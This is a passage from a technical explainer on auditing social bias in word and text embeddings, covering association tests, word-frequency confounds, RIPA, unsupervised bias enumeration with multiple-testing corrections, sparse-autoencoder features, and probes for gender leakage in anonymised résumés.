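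The spread of the 10,000 values is the most useful result, because it shows how much the strength of the same bias varied with context in all four models. Some combined effects ran in the opposite direction to the stereotype. In a test of names and words linked with Mexican American women and European American men, the combined effect size was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2. The earlier results from templates were single points in these wide distributions.

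The p-values are less trustworthy because the model treats the 10,000 samples as separate studies, even though they all use the same few names. If the effect sizes had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average would be 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, and even a negligible combined effect of 0.02 would be highly significant. More samples make the average over contexts more precise, but they don't add names. So it is unsurprising that Guo and Caliskan found a significant combined effect in every test.

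The Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) applies the WEAT to images. The auditor feeds the model photographs or drawings of each concept and compares the resulting vectors. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the original fifteen tests use only about 200 images, some of them from Google Image Search, and cover religion, gender, age, race, sexual orientation, disability, skin tone and weight. With so few pictures per set, incidental differences in lighting, clothing and background can easily affect the result. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that the auditor must also choose which layer of the network to take the vectors from, and that the right choice depends on the model. The firm would need this test only if it embedded applicants' photographs or scans of their résumés.

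### The choice of words

The result of any of these tests can change with the choice of words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives an example. The WEAT classified "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.

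This example is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. With one word in each target set, d is always 2 or −2, because the gap between two numbers is always twice their population standard deviation. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so the strict formula can only give a p-value of 0 or 0.5. If the real division is counted, as it should be, the p-value for "door" and "curtain" is 0.5, which is not significant. Longer lists and a correct p-value would prevent this trick, but an auditor could still try several long lists and report only the one that gave the result she wanted.

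Word lists chosen in good faith can also measure the wrong thing. The longer list of unpleasant words that the original study used with names includes "jail" and "poverty". American writing about race often mentions both, so African American names could lie near these words even if the writers expressed no dislike. The shorter list uses words such as "agony", "nasty" and "awful" instead. Using it with the same names reduced d from 1.50 to 1.28, so words like "jail" and "poverty" can't explain most of the effect. The science list includes "Einstein" and the arts list includes "Shakespeare", both of which are names of men. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) left both names out when it scored the gender of individual words from these lists.

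*Anchoring race* compared several kinds of word list for race in three embeddings. It found that names generally work well, but that American names carried over to other embeddings less well than sub-Saharan African and European names. A firm hiring in Johannesburg should use a list of local names rather than one made for Chicago.

One safeguard is to treat the chosen words as a sample from a larger pool and measure how much the score varies with the sample. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) did this in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*. They tested the "direct bias" score of Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which is the average absolute cosine between each word in a neutral list and a gender direction. They redrew the word lists at random many times and recalculated the score for vectors trained on different Reddit forums. The politics forum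 scored higher on average than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation from the word lists (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by more than the choice of words could explain.

They also found that the score falls as vectors gain dimensions, mostly because cosines between random directions get smaller. In n dimensions, the average size of such a cosine is about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.16 for 25 dimensions and 0.046 for 300. Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 professions in 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. Random directions could account for more than half of that, though real word vectors aren't spread evenly enough for an exact comparison. An auditor comparing a 300-dimensional model with a 4,096-dimensional one should expect smaller cosines from the second for reasons unrelated to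 bias.

### Word frequency

A more serious fault is that word frequency can distort the result. In GloVe and word2vec, the length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs. The cosine divides by this length, so a word can seem more strongly associated with one of two attribute words only because they differ in frequency. Say a word w has a length of 3 and the same dot product, 6, with two attribute words x and y, whose lengths are 4 and 5. Its cosines are 6/12 = 0.50 and 6/15 = 0.40. The WEAT would record an association of 0.10 with x, even though the dot products are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that for these models, under idealised conditions, a neutral word gets a score of zero only if x and y are equally common. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are close to equally common, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

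Their alternative is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It measures how far a word vector extends along the direction from one group word to the other:

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

In the example, w · x and w · y are both 6, so the result is zero, as it should be. With several word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", the group direction is the one that best captures the differences within all the pairs. For word2vec, the score is proportional to the logarithm of how much more often w occurs near x than near y. A researcher can therefore calculate the score from both the vectors and the text, and compare the results to see what training added.

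Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia with those in the text itself. On average, 200 neutral words were no more gendered in the vectors than in the text, but 68 stereotyped words were more gendered, with an average score of 0.45 in the vectors against 0.25 in the text. The score for "nurse" went from −0.19 in the text to −1.05 in the vectors, where negative means female. The likely cause is the same indirect effect as in the *New York Times* study, which pulls "nurse" towards female words that appear in similar contexts. Training doesn't amplify every stereotype, since "doctor" became slightly less gendered. The exact sizes of these changes depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate.

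RIPA also has limits. It requires the group words to come in pairs, as *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* points out, but there is no natural way to pair African American names with European American ones. It also doesn't provide a p-value. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this by arguing that an association is more likely to be accidental when the words rarely occur together, and the vectors alone don't contain those counts. The theory behind RIPA covers only models like GloVe and word2vec. Many text embedding models return vectors of length 1, which removes the problem with lengths but not every effect of frequency.

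One of these other effects undermined apparent evidence that word vectors reflect local prejudice. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to train a separate set of vectors for each area. It then ran a WEAT on each set with Black and white names and pleasant and unpleasant words. Areas with higher WEAT scores also had higher average bias on the IAT. The correlation was 0.23, and the relationship held after controls for poverty, education, population and region.

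Positive words are more common than negative ones, and word embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words even if people write nothing bad about anyone who has it. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live. When the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones, the link with the IAT fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The other four measures of racial hostility had no significant link either, though the link with residential segregation weakened only from −0.19 to −0.12. Even before this correction, three of the five links were in the opposite direction to the one expected, with lower WEAT scores in areas with more racial resentment.

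This finding casts some doubt on the original result for names. In that study, 18 of the 50 African American names were too rare in the web crawl to use, and the rest may well have been rarer than the European American names. Frequency could explain part of the effect size of 1.41, but nobody can tell how much from the published score. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing names that are about equally common. If she can't access a commercial model's training text, she can use counts from a public web corpus as a rough substitute.

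### Scales with two ends

Many tests place a word on a line between two groups. Researchers usually average the vectors of each group's names, subtract one average from the other, and measure where the word falls along the resulting direction. They tend to treat zero as neutral, which assumes that the two groups lie on opposite sides of ordinary vocabulary and equally far from it.

Ohamadike and colleagues tested this assumption in *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026). In three sets of word vectors, they built lines between African and European names and placed 180 everyday words, such as the names of tools and places, on those lines. If zero were neutral, about half the words would have fallen on each side. In vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, at least 99% fell on the European side. Vectors trained on South African news and on Google News leaned the same way, but much less.

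The researchers interpret this as evidence that whiteness is the unmarked norm in writing. Word frequency explained only a small part of the pattern. Their five raters hardly agreed on which words were racially neutral, but a few poor choices couldn't explain why nearly all of the 180 words fell on one side. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern is that the European names lie nearer the middle of the embedding space, as "woman" seems to in some of the models that Rakivnenko and colleagues compared.

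Almost every word falls on the European side, so finding "teacher" there means little without a baseline. The same caution applies when Chuthamsatid and colleagues count how many common words lean female in each model. The auditor can correct for such a shift by subtracting the average score of a large set of neutral words. The ordinary WEAT with names as targets is safer from this shift. If European names have cosines 0.05 higher with every word, their means for pleasant and unpleasant words both rise by 0.05, and the difference stays the same.

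The study also found that a word's position on the line can depend more on its similarity to one group of names than to the other, when it should depend equally on both. In Google News, position followed similarity to the African names much more closely, while in South African news it followed similarity to the European names much more closely. The group with more influence was usually the one around which neutral words were more widely scattered. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this, so the auditor should also report each word's similarity to each group separately, as ML-EAT does at its bottom level.

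### Running and reporting a test today

The firm's third harm statement concerns a stereotype that links men with engineering and women with nursing. To test the vectors for it, the auditor should use the model as the firm does, with the same version, pooling and instructions. The targets can be a few real résumés with different names at the top, instead of sentences like "This is Katie", which the firm will never embed. The attributes are engineering and nursing job adverts. She averages over the résumés to get one association per name, so that the p-value depends on the number of names.

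Before calculating anything, the analyst should fix the word lists, the expected direction of each association, and the number of tests. Each group needs at least eight names, and twenty or thirty are better. The groups' names should be about equally common and suggest similar ages and social classes. She should also run a test with an obvious answer, such as whether engineers' résumés are closer to engineering adverts than nurses' résumés are. If that test fails, either the method or the model is faulty, and a result for names would be meaningless.

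The analyst should report the gap in plain cosines, the effect size d with the type of standard deviation used, the p-value with the real division counted among the permutations, and the four average cosines. She should also show how the gap varies when she redraws the names and changes the résumés. If she runs twenty tests, about one will fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so she has to correct for multiple tests and report all the results, including those that aren't significant. If she compares two models, she should compare each gap with the usual spread of cosines in the same model.

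Suppose she uses 16 names per group and gets these averages:

| | Engineering adverts | Nursing adverts | Association with engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's names | 0.612 | 0.540 | 0.072 |
| Women's names | 0.608 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

The vectors link men's names with engineering more strongly than women's names. The gap is 0.012 (d = 0.9, p = 0.004), and it mostly stays between 0.004 and 0.020 when the names are redrawn, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

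The table shows that both groups' résumés lie closer to the engineering adverts. A woman's name lowers the cosine with those adverts by only 0.004 and raises the cosine with the nursing adverts by 0.008. A report that gave only the effect size would make this look like a large bias against women in engineering. Men who apply for nursing jobs may be harmed more than women who apply for engineering jobs, depending on how closely the other applicants are bunched. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that researchers designed the WEAT to show that vectors reproduce human associations and only later began to use it to predict harm, so the firm still has to check the ranked lists.

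## Searching for associations nobody thought to test

The firm's auditor compared how closely the embedding associated men's and women's names with engineering and nursing, because a harm statement mentioned them. If the same embedding placed Indian surnames of one caste closer to cleaning jobs than surnames of other castes, her test would miss it.

*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) proposed Unsupervised Bias Enumeration (UBE), a method that searches for associations nobody specified in advance. It takes only an embedding and a long list of names as input. UBE groups the names, finds words associated with each group, and reports the associations that are unlikely to be due to chance.

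### What expert lists miss

Experts write tests for the groups they know about. An American expert might overlook caste, for example, as Swinger and colleagues point out. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that most methods start from predefined attributes, usually gender and race. Even when the right groups are known, there are too many combinations to write tests for by hand. Twelve groups form 66 pairs, and comparing every pair on 64 topics would take 4,224 WEATs.

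The words to test are also hard to guess. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, studied forums whose members have their own slang and sometimes their own beliefs. On one of them, The Red Pill, a common belief is that women oppress men, which a standard list of career and family words would not reveal. So the researchers kept the groups fixed and searched the vocabulary. They scored each word by its cosine similarity to the average female word vector minus its cosine similarity to the average male word vector, then examined the adjectives and nouns at both ends of the ranking. UBE searches for the groups as well.

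### How the search works

Swinger and colleagues used first names from American birth records, keeping those that occurred at least 1,000 times between 1938 and 2017. The search has four steps:

1. Clean the names. "May" and "Virginia" have vectors that mostly reflect a month and a state. The researchers trained a classifier to tell names from random common words and dropped the 20% of names that looked least like names to it.
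2. Group the names. K-means clustering starts with a number of centres, 12 by default, and assigns each name to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its names and repeats until the groups settle. It has no information about anyone's race, sex or age.
3. Group the words. The same procedure sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 categories, about 470 words each on average. The categories turn out to cover topics such as food, jobs, sport and crime.
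4. Pick the words. Within each category, assign each word to the group of names it is closest to on average. Then keep the three words per group with the highest scores on this formula:

score = (group average − average of all groups) · (word − category average)

The first subtraction removes what all the names have in common, and the second compares a food word with other food words. Suppose the first subtraction gives (0.2, −0.1) for some group. If the second gives (0.4, −0.2) for one food word, that word scores 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If it gives (0.3, 0.1) for another, that word scores 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05 and ranks lower.

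The result is a table with 12 columns for the groups, 64 rows for the categories, and up to three words in each cell. Each row is in effect a WEAT extended from 2 groups to 12.

### Why an ordinary test would mislead

These words come from a search for the strongest associations, so they would look strong even in an embedding where names and words were unrelated. If 40 words have scores that are pure noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the three highest scores will average about 1.8. Three words chosen in advance would average that high only about once in a thousand tries, so an ordinary test would give p = 0.001 even though no association exists.

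UBE corrects for this by applying the same random rotation to all the word vectors, leaving the name vectors in place, and repeating the search. The rotation preserves the distances between words, such as "nurse" and "doctor", and between names, such as Emily and Lakisha, but removes any real relation between names and words. The algorithm then picks the best three words again for each group and category and records their score. It does this 10,000 times. If three of the rotations score at least as high as the real embedding, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(10,000 + 1), or 0.0004. Adding 1 to the numerator keeps the p-value above zero.

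The rotation test compares one search with another, so the advantage of picking the best words cancels out. However, it only shows that names and words are aligned, which can have several causes. For example, rare names tend to lie near rare words, as in the tweets that van Loon and colleagues studied, and that alignment would also be significant in the test.

There is a second problem. The table has up to 768 cells, and if none contained a real association, about 38 would still fall below p = 0.05. Swinger and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with k × 0.05 / (number of tests). It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that one and all the smaller ones. With five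 tests:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.05 | No | No |

The second result is above its own limit, but the procedure accepts it because the third is within its limit. Without correction, the auditor would have accepted four results. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01, would have left only one.

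The standard guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related. UBE's tests may be neither, since a word that goes to one group is no longer available to the others. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) searched stories by language models for stereotypes and used the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows for any dependence between the tests. The procedure divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For five tests the divisor is 2.28, and only the first result in the table would remain significant.

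Some recent searches correct for neither problem. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues had a language model write everyday decisions, such as whether to call a nurse about a feverish child. They then compared the choices of AI agents playing people of different races, genders or political views. If the groups' choices didn't differ significantly, the model could try again up to three times. Four independent attempts at p < 0.05 would give at least one false finding about 19% of the time. The researchers didn't correct their p-values, so they present their 506 cases as discoveries and don't estimate how common such bias is.

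### What the search found in three embeddings

Swinger and colleagues ran UBE on three public sets of word vectors: word2vec, trained on Google News, and fastText and GloVe, both trained on web text. When they looked up who has the names in each group, they found that the groups differed by race, age and sex. These are six of the twelve word2vec groups, with the words that UBE picked for them from two categories:

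| People with these names | Food words | Job words |
|---|---|---|
| 98% female, born in 1968 on average | cookbook, baking, baked goods | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| 4% female, 86% white | beef, beer, hams | pitchman, retired, pundit |
| 70% Hispanic | tortillas, salsa, tequila | translator, interpreter, smuggler |
| 32% Asian, 56% white | saffron, halal, sweets | shopkeeper, villager, cricketer |
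| 5% female, 32% Black | fried chicken, crawfish, grams | cab driver, jailer, schoolboy |
| Mostly Israeli names | kosher, hummus, bagel | none significant |

The researchers say they might not have thought to define a group of Israeli names, because so few Americans have them. The cells mix different kinds of association. "Kosher" reflects a fact about many people's diets, "smuggler" is an insult, and "grams" is probably noise.

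To find out whether the associations matched known stereotypes, the researchers recruited American crowd workers. Many workers in a pilot didn't recognise the names, so candidates first had to sort 36 names into the twelve groups. Only the 37% who got more than half right went on. For each of the twelve strongest tests per embedding, at least 18 workers matched the word triples to the groups, each represented by five names, according to society's stereotypes, regardless of their own beliefs. They chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have been right about one time in eight. Another 13 to 15 workers rated how offensive the associations were in the cases where the crowd's most common choice agreed with UBE.

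| Embedding | Significant associations | Crowd chose the same group | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The associations rated most offensive included "illegal immigrant" and "drug trafficking" for the mostly Hispanic group in word2vec and "jihad" for a group in fastText that was a third Asian. The researchers kept the names apart from these words in their tables because colleagues had warned that people might find their own name above a list of offensive terms. An auditor sharing similar results within a firm should do the same.

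The agreement is far above chance, so UBE does find real stereotypes. But the crowd can only confirm stereotypes that Americans already know. If an embedding had picked up a prejudice that few workers knew, the crowd would have matched the words with the wrong group, and the finding would have counted against UBE. The 52% of GloVe associations the crowd didn't match could therefore include both noise and the unfamiliar biases the method is meant to find. The crowd also saw only the strongest tests, and the rest may well be less accurate.

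UBE also found many associations in a version of word2vec that Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered to reduce gender bias. The names still separated by sex, into groups that ranged from 5% to 99% female. The groups with the most extreme gender splits had many fewer significant associations than before, and the two most male groups had none. But "registered nurse" and "homebound" were still associated with the group that was 99% female. Racial associations also remained, such as "aggravated robbery" for a group that was 49% Black and "undocumented" for one that was 72% Hispanic. A test for only gender bias, which the alteration targeted, would have missed these racial associations.

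### What remains after the names are deleted

Swinger and colleagues argue that deleting names from résumés is unlikely to be enough to prevent bias, because words associated with the same group are also associated with one another. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". If an applicant mentions college volleyball, her résumé may move closer to an advert for a hostess and further from one for a driver, although the sport is irrelevant to both jobs.

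To see how common this is, they took two groups and two categories at a time. Within each category, they subtracted the second group's average word vector from the first group's, giving two difference vectors. They counted a potential indirect bias whenever these vectors had a positive dot product. The dot product was positive for 99% of the 2,713 combinations in word2vec, 98% in fastText and 97% in GloVe.

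These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because UBE selected all of these words for leaning towards one group or the other. Most of the dot products should therefore be positive, and even a tiny positive number counts. Some of the links are also legitimate, such as the one between "volunteer" and "volunteers". Still, the figures show that the differences between groups of names also appear in ordinary vocabulary. To learn how much this affects its ranking, the firm would have to remove the names and measure how the ranking of real résumés changes.

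### Red flags, green lights and blind spots

Swinger and colleagues suggest that engineers treat problematic associations as a red flag, which could lead them to choose another embedding or watch for those associations in the application. The researchers write that little or no bias can be "a useful green light" that the embedding is usable. They add that which biases are problematic depends on the application, as it did for the résumé ranker and the film service.

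Whether a green light is justified depends partly on how well tests on the vectors predict harm in use. It also depends on what the search could have found, and UBE has several blind spots:

- It finds only groups with distinctive names. With first names, no group was largely Asian American, however many groups the researchers asked for. With surnames, one appeared that included Yu, Feng and Nakamura. Disabled people have no distinctive names, and the researchers are unsure how far UBE can detect bias against non-binary people, although some terms for transgender people did appear.
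- The groups depend on the list of names. Each name counted once, which gave rarer names more influence. When the researchers sampled names by how many people have them, the groups mostly reflected only sex and age, and one could consist entirely of people called Michael.
- It can overlook strong associations. A fourth word in a category never appears, and neither does a word outside the 30,000. If a stereotype concerns two groups, each word goes to only one of them. A group whose names lie near the middle of the space may also take words from the others, because the assignment uses plain similarity.
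- It was built for static word vectors, which most firms no longer use.

The firm could adapt the method to its text embedding model, since the algorithm can in principle compare any two sets of items. The auditor would insert several thousand names into the same few résumés, average the vectors for each name, and subtract the overall average before clustering them. Instead of words, she would use all the adverts the firm has published, sorted into categories, and look for the three adverts in each category that lean most towards each group of names. As with the WEAT, she should also report each gap in plain cosines.

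### Later ways of searching

Newer methods differ in what must be specified in advance. *WordBias* (2021) is an interactive tool for exploring combinations of groups in word vectors. It links a word with Christian men if the word is strongly associated with both Christians and men. This is quick, but it would miss a stereotype that applies only to the combination. *Marked Personas* (2023) examines a language model's descriptions of people. For a group such as Black women, it finds words that distinguish their descriptions from those of both men and white people, so it needs no word list.

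For image-text models, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a broad list of words instead of an open search. The list has 374 words in ten categories, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). The researchers tested CLIP, a model that puts images and text in the same embedding space. For each word, they retrieved the photographs of faces that CLIP associated with it and checked the age, gender and race of the people shown. They found biases against combinations of groups that earlier studies of CLIP had missed.

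The most active line of work now uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognisable concept, which a language model can name by reading the texts that activate the feature most. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) applied this method to E5. Its autoencoder learned 12,288 features and recovered 93% of the variation in the vectors, even though only 32 features are active for any one sentence. Switching off a feature named "Industrial Safety" dropped a query's top search result to ninth place.

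Shin and Kim leave filtering biased concepts to future work, but an auditor could already use such features to discover associations without choosing attribute words first. She could swap the names on the firm's résumés and list the features that change. She would still have to check the features' labels. One of Shin and Kim's features responded to Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero because they share a name.

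*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used features to examine a gender classifier built on CLIP. Strengthening the "bearded" or "glasses" feature in a photograph's vector pushed the classifier towards "male", and strengthening "blonde" pushed it towards "female". Beards are a reasonable clue to someone's sex, but glasses are a much poorer one.

The same technique works on embeddings of people's records. For *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the purchase histories of about 5,000 Americans, then searched in plain language for new parents and people who had recently moved. The top results contained about five times as many of these people as a random selection would. Named features let a company find and remove sensitive information, but they also make it easier for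 anyone with access to the embeddings to infer that information about customers.

An auditor can also search the text itself. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for pairs of features that often occur in the same document but have dissimilar labels. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. To check the method, the researchers hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian with many emoji, among 990 others. The method recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only on some attempts. However, the company that supplied the ready-made autoencoder had removed many harmful features from it, possibly including some of the most useful ones for finding bias.

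All these methods look for what is present, so they can miss harms that consist of an omission. *RAIGen* (2026) reports that searches for unknown biases in image generators mainly find the attributes that dominate the pictures and miss those that the model suppresses. If the firm's lists never included anyone who had taken a career break, a search for strong associations might not reveal that omission.

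People also have to judge what a search turns up. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) tests whether word vectors can predict which objects people regard as stereotypes. Given one object that was a stereotype and one that wasn't, the best model ranked them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Le Jeune and colleagues' study of stories, 247 people in the United Kingdom rated more than 1,500 associations. They judged only about 15% of the associations that the models produced to be harmful.

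Human judges can mistake a familiar stereotype for a fact. In one case that Alexander and colleagues showed to the public, AI agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another found it realistic. Swinger and colleagues reduced this risk by asking workers to match words with groups before they knew UBE's answer, so the workers didn't have to decide whether a stereotype was true.

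## Testing whether the vectors reveal a person's group

The tests so far compare names with other words or with adverts. After the firm deletes the name from a résumé, other clues to the applicant's gender or ethnicity can remain, and the résumé's vector may preserve them. Researchers call this leakage and measure it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a person's group from the vector alone.

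### Training and testing a probe

The firm's auditor could test for gender leakage in four steps:

1. Collect résumés from past applicants who stated their gender, delete names and pronouns, and compute the vectors with the firm's own model and settings.
2. Put about 80% of the applicants in a training set and the rest in a test set. If someone applied three times, all three résumés must go in the same set. Otherwise the probe could recognise the person instead of the gender.
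3. Train the probe on the training set. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the applicant is a woman.
4. Predict the gender of the applicants in the test set, and compare the score with what someone could achieve without the vectors.

The auditor should run the probe on the firm's résumés rather than on a public dataset. Orgad and Belinkov compared how easily a probe could extract gender from several models with how unequally those models treated men and women when predicting occupations. The two measures were correlated when the probe used biographies from the occupation task (r² = 0.567), but not when it used sentences from another dataset (r² = 0.025).

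### What the score has to beat

Suppose the test set contains 700 men and 300 women, and the probe is right 72% of the time. Labelling everyone a man would be right 70% of the time. Very different probes can reach 72%:

| | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labelled a man | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 70% | 50% |
| Probe A | 680 of 700 | 40 of 300 | 72% | 55% |
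| Probe B | 504 of 700 | 216 of 300 | 72% | 72% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two groups' shares of correct labels. Probe A labels 97% of the men and 13% of the women correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. Probe B does equally well on both groups. With these group sizes, an accuracy of 72% is compatible with any balanced accuracy from 53% to 80%, so the auditor can conclude little from accuracy alone. The two measures can differ even more when the groups are very unequal in size. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports differences of up to 0.55 in a task where some classes were rare.

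The auditor can also make the groups the same size before training the probe, as *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) did for gender when probing embeddings of people's online profiles. Or she can report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however many men and women there are.

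An AUC above 0.5 may reflect only the jobs people apply for. Suppose 60% of the women apply for nursing jobs and 40% for engineering jobs, while 10% of the men apply for nursing and 90% for engineering. Guessing gender from the job alone would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.75. A probe with the same score may have learned only to tell nurses from engineers, a distinction the vectors need to encode anyway.

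He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, therefore recommend also testing within each category, which in this example means testing among nurses and among engineers separately. They removed information about whether the patient had a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays. Afterwards, a probe could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A probe on all the patients did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, so that test by itself might have suggested that no information about the tubes was left.

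### How strong the probe should be

Logistic regression is a linear probe, so it can miss information that depends on combinations of a vector's numbers. Suppose women's vectors are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), and logistic regression gives everyone a probability of one half. A small neural network could separate the groups perfectly, because the product of the two numbers is positive for women and negative for men. A linear probe that does no better than chance doesn't prove that the vectors are free of gender. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) used both kinds of probe to look for patients' race in representations of medical records, and it warns that a stronger classifier might still find more.

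But a strong probe may memorise the answers instead of extracting them from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with probes that labelled words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network. The network's high score on the real labels is therefore weaker evidence about what the vectors encode.

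*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The paper's own method looked the least selective when tested with random labels and the most selective by another measure. The random-label test is still useful as a warning about memorisation.

Testing on unseen applicants prevents the firm's probe from succeeding by memorising people, but the probe could still memorise universities. To check, the auditor could assign each university a random label and see whether the probe can learn to predict that label for new applicants. If it can, some of its success in predicting gender may come from learning the proportion of women at each university, which wouldn't help with applicants from universities it hasn't seen.

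Another approach measures how easily a probe can extract the attribute. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With two groups, each label takes one bit if Bob can't predict it. Alice sends a first batch at one bit per label, and both train the same probe on it. They use the probe to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat. If the probe gave the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean fewer bits.

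For example, take 1,000 applicants in batches of 100, 100, 200 and 600. If encoding each gender label takes an average of 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 bits in these batches, the total is 100 + 90 + 140 + 300 = 630 bits. The compression is the uncompressed length divided by this total, 1,000/630 = 1.59. If another model's vectors reduce the average to 0.5 bits from the second batch on, the total is 550 bits and the compression is 1.82. Both probes end up equally good, but the second learns to predict gender from fewer examples.

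This measure can distinguish cases that accuracy alone does not. In one of Voita and Titov's tests, a neural probe was 93.7% accurate on real word labels and 96.3% accurate on random ones, but sending the real labels took 173 kilobits and sending the random ones took 302.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses compression to compare models that predict occupations from biographies. Compression was 4.12 for a model trained normally and 1.70 for one trained on texts without first names or gendered words. CEAT, the association test that uses real sentences, found no difference between them. However, a network with random weights scored even higher, at 5.61, probably because the biographies contained words such as "she", which affect the vectors even in an untrained network. An auditor should run this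 baseline too, to separate what the model has learned from what any network would carry over from its input.

### Gender in anonymised German résumés

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested for leakage in résumés written by language models. They took 30 real profiles, without names or genders, from a German job-matching company and combined each with 40 names. There were 10 German and 10 Turkish names for each gender. Each model wrote a résumé for all 1,200 combinations, so every name was paired with the same qualifications.

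The researchers then deleted the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles. For example, they replaced both "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (a male and a female specialist) with "Fach-mann/-frau". They trained logistic regression on weighted word counts, kept all résumés from the same profile on the same side of the split, and repeated the procedure 30 times. The groups were the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

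| Model | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 68.7% | 56.6% |

The best clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen 8B all used more for women. ChatGPT tended to use the gendered title for men, so merging "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" did not remove this clue. For ChatGPT, the classifier used only about five words on average. A reader would probably not notice anything wrong with either version.

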